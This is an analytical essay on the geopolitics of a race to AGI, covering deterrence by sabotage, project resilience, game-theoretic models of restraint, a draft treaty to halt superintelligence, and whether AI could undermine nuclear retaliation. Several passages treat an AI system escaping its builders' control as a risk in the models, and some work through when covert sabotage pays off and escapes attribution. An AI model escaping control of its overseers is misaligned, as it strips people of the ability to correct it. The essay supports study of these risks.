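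The biggest weakness of punishment is that the victim has to know whom to punish. Suppose Bloc B expects harm of 25 from Bloc A's finished system. A large strike with a 60% chance of success is worth 15 to Bloc B, before counting its cost. Bloc A will certainly know who did it, so even a 20% chance of a response that does harm of 100 makes the expected punishment 20, and the strike isn't worthwhile. A small act of sabotage that costs 0.1 and has only a 10% chance of stopping the project is worth 2.5 before its cost. Bloc A has a 20% chance of tracing it, and would then have an even chance of responding with something that does harm of 10. The expected punishment is 1, so Bloc B still gains from the sabotage.

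In this example, Bloc A can deter the sabotage without threatening anything more severe if it raises its chance of tracing the attack to about 50%. This supports Mueller's recommendation to invest in attribution. An attack small enough to hide may not achieve much, but a series of them might. Each one could also lead to a larger conflict if Bloc A discovered it or blamed the wrong state.

### Making peace more attractive

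Bloc A can use reassurance and rewards to persuade Bloc B that it can live with Bloc A in the lead. Mueller's examples include joint development by American and Chinese companies, openness about American intentions, and deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable. A group of countries building AI together without China might also reassure it, if China expected the other members to restrain the United States.

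He is cautious about all of this because reputations change slowly and a suspicious government can nearly always find some action that confirms its suspicions. Promised benefits can stop, so they work best when they continue over time and depend on both sides behaving well. That is difficult to arrange if AGI would make the builder independent of its partners, because nothing would then hold the builder to the bargain. He expects reassurance to work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

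Deliberate vulnerability also has practical problems. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and the industry's size and duplication would make it hard to expose enough of it to reassure anyone.

Mueller is fairly optimistic about the approaches in combination, partly because wars between states are rare, particularly in the past 80 years, even though states have always had plenty of reasons to dislike each other. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. That is a large exception, because leaders who believe this are exactly the ones who worry Katzke and Futerman. Mueller also concedes that major wars usually occur because clever and reasonably well-informed leaders made poor decisions.

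He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. But governments have much less influence over such claims than AI companies, which have good reasons to exaggerate when seeking investors.

China's leaders may also not want to stop the American project. Mueller suggests they could let American companies do the expensive early work, obtain the results by espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use. Under this plan, an attack would destroy something they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the American government could control what a private laboratory had built.

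### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an American strategy based on this emphasis on protection. In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. A force that can do this doesn't have to launch at the first alarm, which makes a crisis less dangerous. Developments of this kind helped to stabilise the Cold War rivalry and inspired the proposed strategy.

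The Rideout strategy is based on the view that an all-out race to AGI, driven by the belief that the first state to finish will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is a serious danger to American security. It is meant to make the United States able to cope whether or not that happens. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, which might change quickly and tempt the rival into aggression. Rideout would give priority to avoiding disaster during the race and keeping future leaders' options open, and it is explicitly not a strategy for winning the race or slowing it down.

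Resilience makes an attack on the United States less likely to work. Countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose by finishing second, which weakens its own reason to attack a rival who is ahead. In the bargaining example, Bloc B attacked if it expected its chance of winning a war to fall suddenly by more than about 0.078. If good countermeasures cut an expected fall from 0.3 to 0.07, Bloc A could again make an offer that kept the peace.

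The most uncertain part of the strategy is whether countermeasures could do this. A defence department would have to prepare for weapons that no one has designed yet, and adapt faster than a rival with better AI could improve them. This seems possible if progress takes years. But if a rival went from AGI to superintelligence in months, as supporters of MAIM fear, earlier preparations might be of little use. Some countermeasures could also alarm the rival, as a missile defence can alarm the state whose missiles it is meant to stop.

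Governments may have reason to invest in resilience even if they think nobody will attack them. A July 2026 RAND analysis of AI accidents and disruption treats a country's ability to manage such risks as a source of strategic advantage. If damaging incidents become common, a country that handles them well could do better in the long run than one that merely develops AI faster. Preparing for accidents, however, only partly prepares a country for attacks.

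### What protection leaves untouched

A project that nobody would gain by attacking can continue at full speed. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: war, being overtaken, and losing control of the AI. Protecting the projects addresses only the first. MAIM, if it worked, would at least slow all the builders down, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as an advantage of deterrence by sabotage, despite their worries about escalation.

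In the earlier examples, Bloc A gains 10 if it finishes and keeps control of its system, loses 10 if the system escapes its control, and loses 3 if Bloc B sabotages the project. It thinks there is a 40% chance of losing control, so its expected gain from finishing is 2. Bloc B loses 10 if Bloc A finishes, and loses 1 by attacking.

With one site and a 60% chance of successful sabotage, Bloc B will attack if it sees a bid for dominance begin. A bid is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 to Bloc A, so Bloc A doesn't make one and Bloc B doesn't attack. With five sites, an attack would reduce Bloc B's losses by only 0.8 on average, which is less than Bloc B would lose by attacking. Bloc B leaves the project alone, and Bloc A finishes a system that it thinks has a 40% chance of escaping its control.

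The result changes if Bloc A believes the chance of losing control is only 4%. Finishing is then worth 9.2, and even with one exposed site a bid is worth about 1.9, so Bloc A goes ahead and Bloc B attacks. Exposure now leads to war instead of restraint, and protection would prevent that war. Whether to protect projects or leave them open to sabotage therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the builders think their own systems are. The worst case is probably a builder that wrongly believes the danger is small, because exposure would lead it into a war and protection would let it finish a dangerous system.

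A protected builder is also unlikely to slow down on its own if doing so would not make a catastrophe less likely, as is the case in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Defenders of resilience can reply that a calmer race leaves more time to solve the problem of control, even though resilience was never meant to solve it. A builder that fears attack has a reason to skip safety tests so that it can finish before the attack comes, and resilience removes that reason. Resilience also gives leaders time to investigate a suspicious failure before they retaliate, because one failure no longer threatens the whole project.

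This reply seems right but incomplete, because fear of attack is only one source of haste. A builder that is fully protected from attack may still fear that its rival will finish first. Rideout's countermeasures, if they worked, could reduce that fear by making it possible to survive finishing second. Even then, governments would have to choose to spend the extra time on safety. Partly for this reason, Mazarr pairs resilience with mutual restraint, whereas Frelinger and Mueller do not try to change the pace of development.

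### When protection looks like preparation

Hardening a project can also persuade a rival that the builder is seeking dominance, but it is weaker evidence if innocent builders often harden their projects too. Suppose Bloc B gives a 20% chance that Bloc A is seeking dominance, and thinks that a state seeking dominance would harden its project 90% of the time. If an innocent builder would do so only 10% of the time, seeing the project hardened should raise Bloc B's estimate to 69%. If an innocent builder would do so 60% of the time, to keep out criminals and spies, the estimate should rise only to 27%.

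Routine protection is therefore less alarming than protection that suddenly appears when a project is close to success. This is a reason to start early and set the same security standards for all large AI facilities. Supporters of MAIM propose an agreement not to fortify such facilities, but if states generally kept to it, a builder that strengthened its defences for ordinary reasons would look much more like a state preparing for dominance.

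Starting early can't solve the whole problem, because protection still weakens Bloc B's threat to disable the system, whatever Bloc A's motives. As Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues, the pre-emptive strikes in his first approach could also suggest to a rival that the builder is preparing for war. A builder that relied only on spare capacity, repair and attribution would give a much weaker signal of war preparation, though it would still be free to finish the system.

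## The case that only agreed restraint removes the incentive

Protecting a project from attack does not stop a rival from fearing the finished system. Threats of sabotage might hold the builder back, but Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such threats would work only for some years. Supporters of agreed restraint think protection and sabotage change what an attacker would lose or achieve but leave in place the coming shift in power that makes a rival want to attack. If neither bloc builds the system, or if they control it jointly, a rival has much less reason to attack. Chadefaux's proof supports this view, since fully informed rivals in his model never go to war if they can bargain over the shift itself.

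The harder question is whether two blocs that distrust each other would keep such an agreement.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Pessimists usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

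*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model that can produce both situations. Two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster pace with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that finishes first gets $A$, and the other gets a smaller amount, $B$, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one speeds up, the cautious country's chance falls to $x$. If either speeds up, both lose $c$, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

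Speeding up alone therefore improves a country's prospects, before counting the shared cost, by

$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B).$$

Suppose $A = 10$, $B = 2$ and $x = 0.25$, so that $g = 2$. If the shared cost is only 1, the blocs are in a prisoner's dilemma (Bloc A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| $c = 1$ | Bloc B holds back | Bloc B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Bloc A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

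Bloc A gets 7 instead of 6 by racing against a cautious rival, and 5 instead of 3 by racing against a fast one. Bloc B faces the same choice, so both race and get 5, when they could have had 6. If the shared cost is 3 and everything else stays the same, they are in a trust dilemma:

| $c = 3$ | Bloc B holds back | Bloc B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Bloc A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

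Now Bloc A does best by matching Bloc B, whether Bloc B holds back or races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the blocs have to coordinate on the better outcome.

The belief that moves a state from one table to the other is that haste creates more shared danger than a better chance of finishing first is worth. But that belief isn't enough on its own, because a bloc in the trust dilemma also has to think its rival is probably holding back. If $q$ is the probability it gives to this, holding back is the better choice when

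$$q > \frac{g}{c}.$$

Bloc A has to be at least 67% confident in Bloc B's restraint when $c = 3$, but only 20% confident when $c = 10$. If $c$ is smaller than $g$, no amount of confidence is enough, and the blocs are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% confident its rival will do the same, which illustrates why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But that threshold depends entirely on the payoffs they chose, and a government that saw less danger in racing would demand much better evidence.

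### Why the danger might outweigh the prize

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma because anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to build it to be very dangerous. The race could lead to war. A system able to defeat the world's armed forces would also be just as threatening to its builder if the builder lost control of it, and the very fast progress that such an advantage requires would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

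They also describe a danger inside the winning country. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race would increase this danger because the project would have to be quick and secret, with hardly any public oversight.

However, a decisive advantage also makes the prize larger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser still gains something from AGI. If losing meant domination by the winner, so that $B$ was −10 instead of 2, $g$ would rise from 2 to 5 and a shared cost of 3 would no longer make restraint stable. Restraint would then depend largely on whether leaders expect to keep control of what they build, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. Leaders who expect to be in command may not worry about the danger of a coup.

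Even a government that takes loss of control seriously might race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if American leaders cared no more about humanity as a whole than before.

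The cooperative outcome in Abraham and colleagues' model would do little to prevent an attack. Both countries develop AI more slowly, but one still finishes first, and the other may still want to stop it. Katzke and Futerman have in mind a stronger agreement in which nobody builds superintelligence.

### Keeping an agreement over time

Countries make this choice repeatedly, and Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive. If it doesn't, both countries collect some benefit from ordinary AI progress and choose again. In one version, if either country breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

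This can make restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the table with $c = 1$, suppose a round without AGI gives each bloc 1 if both are cautious and 0.5 if both race, while a bloc that races alone gets 1.5. Restraint then holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%. Above that, the agreement breaks down because too few rounds are likely to remain for the threat of a permanent race to deter either bloc.

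The model keeps this chance the same in every round, whereas in reality it would presumably rise as the technology improved. An agreement might then hold for years and fail near the end. It might also fail earlier, since each side would have a reason to break it before the other did. (In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, rational players never cooperate at all, because the reasoning works backwards from the end.)

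*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a later RAND model in which the uncooperative choice is sabotage. The model starts with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries adopt a policy of sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, however, find that repetition can help, so its effect seems to depend on how a model sets up the choices and payoffs.

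Both models allow cooperation if the shared dangers are large enough. Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that these risks could create the conditions for cooperating on nonproliferation. This result describes what governments would do if they held certain beliefs, and isn't evidence that they hold them.

### What a treaty would contain

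The most detailed proposal for stopping the race is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). The treaty would put a council led by the United States and China in charge of the halt, which would last for decades if necessary.

The treaty would limit the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing systems.

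To enforce these limits, states would have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. The United States and China could each use their own intelligence services to check compliance, and would promise not to obstruct each other's.

The treaty would also restrict research, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. They propose it because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. At the historical rate they cite, a threefold reduction each year, a system that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take fewer than $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and so need no approval. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At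 the fastest rate, the same change would take less than 14 months.

Checking what people are thinking about is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The treaty would also protect and reward whistleblowers. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but the drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

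They also say the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, delay useful technology, risk exposing secrets and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Force under a treaty

Under the draft treaty, states would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt the project by other means, which Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers. Military force would remain available as a last resort, so the treaty would change who threatens an attack, and over what, without ending the threat.

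The change could still make an attack much less likely. Under MAIM, Bloc B decides for itself when Bloc A has gone too far, probably on poor evidence. Under the treaty, both would have agreed on the limit beforehand, and inspectors would supply much of the evidence. A smaller country that started a forbidden project would face the United States and China together, which should discourage most governments from trying.

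The treaty is weakest if the United States or China breaks it. The other would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, as it would have had to without a treaty, and it might have to decide quickly. Scher and colleagues chose to leave existing chips in place to preserve the benefits of current AI, but they acknowledge that this would let a country that abandoned the treaty move fast. If states instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and others would have much longer to respond.

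Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement. They contrast their view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They argue that if leaders understood how dangerous a race was, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to make them comply. But compliance would then still depend on the threat of attack, even if the treaty didn't mention it. That fear would also work only on leaders who understood the danger, and a government that broke the treaty probably wouldn't.

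Under some proposals, the main powers would build and control superintelligence together. A joint project would reduce the fear that a rival will finish alone, but its members might still fear that one of them would seize the system or copy the research and leave. It would also do little about loss of control. Scher and colleagues reject the idea for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align such a system. They would consider a globally monitored project only after researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems.

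### Restraint without a limit on AI

As an alternative to MAIM, Michael Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States make this promise part of its official doctrine. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it intends to subjugate others. The two countries could work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

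He combines these promises with better intelligence about AI programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which he considers most important. Resilience includes protecting society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents, as well as protecting data centres. He calls the strategy "Resilient Equilibrium".

Promises not to attack would be far easier to agree on than a ban, because neither country would have to stop building. But such a promise is least reliable when it matters most, because a government that thought it was about to lose its independence would have little reason to keep it. Mazarr recognises that promises can't solve the problem while there is so little trust, and presents them as a basis for further measures. His case relies on the gradual transition he expects, and he accepts that leaders could become more willing to attack if a single profound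 threshold emerged.

Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, also recommends that the United States and China hold talks on reducing AI risks, to make coexistence a little more acceptable to both. Such talks might help a government find out whether a failure was an accident before it retaliated, but they wouldn't by themselves limit what either country builds.

### Can states verify restraint without exposing secrets?

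Arms control often fails because inspectors see too little for anyone to trust the agreement, or so much that they may learn things that would help their own side in a war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter in Kreps et al., argue that AI is in a "dead zone" where states can't avoid both problems.

Vaynman and Volpe consider proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine them closely. AI is also spread so widely through the economy and the armed forces that a close examination would reveal a lot of other information. An inspector can visit a nuclear reactor without learning much about a country's army, but checking an advanced AI model might mean seeing its algorithms, its training data and how the state plans to use it.

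Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they think that huge data centres would make a project to build superintelligence stand out, and that no economy would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. States could also keep their training computers separate from those that run military systems, so that inspectors would see less.

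Katzke and Futerman have the better argument if inspectors only need to find large training runs. Their argument is weaker if companies develop superintelligence step by step, as improved versions of products people already use, because the forbidden project would then look like ordinary business. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train across many sites or with much less computation. Inspectors who count chips would also face some secrecy. Barnett, who supports the option of restraint, warns that states may have many AI chips in military data centres they are unwilling to open.

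Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. These could include digital watermarks, separate hardware, or a requirement that military systems show how they reach decisions. The cartel would not restrict AI development. Countries outside it would have to adopt the standards to get advanced military AI from its members.

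Policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, which made them easy to tell apart.

The cartel could reduce suspicion in ordinary military competition, but it isn't meant for a race in which one side might win everything. Vaynman and Volpe assume the major powers will reach important AI milestones at about the same time. In a footnote, they say a cartel is possible only if being first to AGI doesn't give a state "massive preemptive advantages to eliminate adversaries". If that condition holds, a rival has much less reason to attack even without a cartel.

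### The end of the race

Good verification could also cause problems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "suicide region" for the situation in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this model, "preemption" means deploying a system early to beat a rival, not a military attack.

The model is much more pessimistic than Abraham and colleagues' model because it starts with the race already under way and each player assumes the other will deploy. This makes $q$ zero in the formula for the trust dilemma, so no shared danger is large enough to make holding back worthwhile.

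Verification helps while both sides are far from finishing. If the leader can see that its rival won't be ready for a long time, it can slow down and test its system. Near the end, the effect reverses. A state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy its own system before it is safe, because it expects to lose everything if it waits. The model doesn't include military attack, but the same information could plainly lead a state to attack instead.

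The proposed remedy is to share the prize. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the system is safe, $D$ the cost of a catastrophe to each side and $I$ the cost of building the system. The loser has to receive at least the share

$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

to remove the pressure to deploy too early. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, this comes to about 48%, and a more dangerous system would bring it closer to half. The winner would have to hand over almost half of its gains just when nobody could force it to, which is the commitment problem again. Sharing would be more believable if both sides had some control over the system before it was finished, or if the winner still depended on the loser for something important.

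States would have the best chance of avoiding this last stage if they agreed to stop well before it. Barnett argues that waiting also makes an agreement harder to enforce. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Once a dangerous model exists, states would have to monitor even small clusters, and they might never be able to prove to each other that they had deleted every copy. Barnett considers the creation of such a model, like the discovery of better algorithms, almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later change its mind.

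The prospect of a ban could temporarily speed up the race, because states might stockpile chips before it took effect. An early agreement would leave less time for stockpiling, but it would require governments to give up something valuable while many still doubt that superintelligence is coming. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start with measures that require relatively little sacrifice and keep the option of restraint open.

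## Whether finishing first would overturn nuclear retaliation

Before a government decides whether to accept limits on AI or risk war over a rival's project, it has to judge what the first state to build advanced AI could do to a nuclear-armed opponent. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this question matters more than who wins the race. In their view, the winner won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. Otherwise, the race is dangerous whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

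In the inequality for preventive attack, $p \cdot s \cdot h \cdot M > c + qR$, the case for attacking depends heavily on $s$, the chance of a decisive shift in power. Bloc B put $s$ at 50% in the earlier example. If it trusts its own nuclear forces enough to put $s$ at 5%, an attack is worth only 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.75. Mounting the attack costs 1, so Bloc B would not attack even if it expected no retaliation.

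### Three ways to lose the ability to retaliate

A second-strike capability depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons between land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China drive some of their missiles from place to place on large trucks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, describe three ways in which AI might help an attacker overcome such forces:

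- It could help to find and destroy them all at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike".
- It could help to disable the networks that detect an attack and carry the order to retaliate.
- It could improve missile defences until they stopped whatever the other side managed to launch.

A lead in wealth or conventional weapons would not be enough. James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war underlies the attack formula, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the stronger side usually wins a war between major powers without nuclear weapons. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. The American economy is almost 1,000 times larger than North Korea's, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out, yet the United States struggles to get its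 way there.

### Why Fearon expects retaliation to survive

Fearon uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that even this would not make a disarming strike reliable, because the strike would be complex and impossible to test realistically, and the target would have many cheap countermeasures.

To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to neutralize submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, many of them involving equipment or people that might fail. If a hypothetical plan had 1,000 essential steps and each independently had a 99.9% chance of working, the whole plan would have only a 37% chance of working. The attacker could add spare capacity but would have to guess where it was needed.

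People make complex systems such as air traffic control reliable by running them and fixing what goes wrong, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. An AI system might forecast the result better than human planners could, but its owners would have no data to tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

The target can also make the attacker's task harder, even without equally good AI. It can build decoys, cover roads with netting, disconnect equipment from outside networks, or choose its movements by coin toss. Even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss without detailed information about it. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon draws on, thinks combining enough sensor data to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his suggestion that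 AI could also improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

Missile defence faces similar difficulties, and decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Sam Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

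The vulnerability of command networks is harder to judge. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, though an attack might only delay a response. An attacker can't test its software on the real network without seeming to start a nuclear war. Some states have also arranged to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders for that situation, and the Soviet "dead hand" system served the same purpose.

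Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI system that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts one is possible. His argument also applies only to states that have arranged their forces well, so it is less reassuring for a country with a small or exposed arsenal. It mostly concerns the attacker's confidence. A cautious leader in Bloc A would probably find it persuasive, but Bloc B's leaders have to guess how much confidence Bloc A's leaders would want before attacking.

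### What a 95% effective strike leaves behind

The podcast's summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), uses the example of a first strike that is 95% effective, while Winter-Levy spoke of destroying 90% of an arsenal. Both examples are meant to show that the surviving weapons could still do enormous damage.

Suppose Bloc B has 300 warheads and the attack has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others:

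| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | about 1 in 50 trillion |
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

With a 95% chance of destroying each warhead, Bloc A should expect 15 to survive and has practically no chance of destroying them all. To have even odds of destroying every warhead, it would need a 99.8% chance against each one.

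The assumption that warheads survive independently of one another is unrealistic, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 of them, so survivors would tend to come in large groups. "95% effective" could therefore also describe a strike with a 95% chance of destroying everything and a 5% chance of missing a submarine. In the break-even formula for a nuclear first strike, with $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, a 95% chance of complete success lowers the prize needed to justify an attack to about 6. A leader told that a strike would be "95% effective" would need to ask which kind of strike the adviser meant.

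Strategists also disagree about how much 15 surviving warheads would matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think a first strike is pointless unless it destroys nearly everything. The "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, sees a big difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If missile defences stopped 80% of the 15 warheads, three would get through. Whether a government would accept that is a political judgement that better AI can't settle.

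Bloc A could gain a lot even without a disarming strike. Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear threats are believable only when a state's most vital interests are at stake. A country that lost the race might keep its own territory safe but lose wars elsewhere, because it couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over them. This suggests that a coalition's members without nuclear weapons would have the most to fear from a rival that finished first, because their safety would depend on whether an ally was willing to risk nuclear war for them.

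### A wide lead or a fast one

The main argument against this confidence is economic. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) accepts that disarming a major nuclear power has been practically impossible so far. It attributes this mostly to the cost of the necessary satellites, interceptors and other systems, and argues that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

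His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the ratio reverses. Bloc A can then counter each missile its rival adds for a tenth of the missile's price.

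The example needs a hundredfold fall in the price of interceptors, but Pimpale's general forecast is that costs will fall about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million and only make the two sides even. Cheap decoys would then shift the advantage back towards the side firing the missiles.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American space-launch companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include materials and manufacturing, by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of these further savings, because design and testing account for most of the cost of many components. His forecast is possible, but AI would have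 to transform much more than office work.

He also argues that Bloc A could respond to each countermeasure faster than Bloc B could invent a new one. More accurate missiles might let Bloc A use smaller warheads and kill far fewer civilians, which would weaken a political restraint on striking first. But many of the countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe are simple enough to adopt without a technological breakthrough.

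Speed could matter as much as cost. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy compared the time a state takes to turn AI progress into a military advantage with the time its rivals need to adapt. If the advantage comes first, it opens a window of vulnerability in which the rivals' forces are less safe than usual. This could happen because AI improves very quickly or a government is slow to react.

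Such windows have probably opened before. Winter-Levy says that the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, though never good enough for a splendid first strike. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay by Pimpale, describes a period in the 1950s when the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. It also describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that destroying every Soviet missile silo might be possible under generous assumptions. The United States did not attack in any of these cases, but its leaders did not believe that the Soviet Union was about to complete a superintelligence.

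A window could be hard to detect if it came from software. Bloc A might use AI to learn much more from intelligence it already collects, and Bloc B might not find out. The large construction projects in Pimpale's argument would be easier to notice and would take longer. He estimates that after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, a state would need two to five years to build them. The improvements that are hardest to detect would therefore cover only part of the task, and the rest would give Bloc B more warning.

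### Why a false belief could still matter

In the inequality, $s$ is what Bloc B's leaders believe, whether or not they are right. If they wrongly put it at 0.9 and nothing else changes, an attack is worth 13.5, and they will attack unless they believe the chance of nuclear retaliation is at least 12.5%.

While Bloc B's nuclear forces are secure, they limit how harshly Bloc A dares to respond to sabotage. If Bloc B expects to lose that protection within two years, it has a reason to act now. Pimpale lists sabotage of the leader's AI programme among the lagging state's options, along with a larger arsenal and an arms-control treaty. He thinks sabotage can work only before the leader has trained AI systems good enough to give it a lasting lead, and that the most extreme attacks would probably start wars. He doubts that the leader would sign a treaty that helped only its rival.

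A frightened government might instead build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or reduce the number of steps before a launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that such measures protect the ability to retaliate but make accidental launches more likely, especially in states with less money and experience. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capabilities are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed.

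It could be just as dangerous if Bloc A's leaders wrongly believed they could disarm Bloc B. Fearon considers a planned attack on this basis unlikely and worries more about the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in a crisis. But he adds that if each side suspects the other has broken into its computer networks, both might be more cautious about starting a complicated operation, because neither can be sure it will work.

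Governments could reduce these fears by making their ability to retaliate visibly secure. That costs money and can look threatening, but unlike an agreement to stop AI development, it doesn't require a rival's cooperation. This is difficult because Bloc B has to do it before the fear takes hold, preferably without adopting a launch policy that creates a new danger.

### How large and how lasting a lead would be

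These arguments all depend on one bloc being well ahead for long enough to use its advantage. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, close to the six months that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025. He thinks the lead could easily reverse, because China has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centres. Both estimates are rough, so their similarity doesn't show that the gap has been stable.

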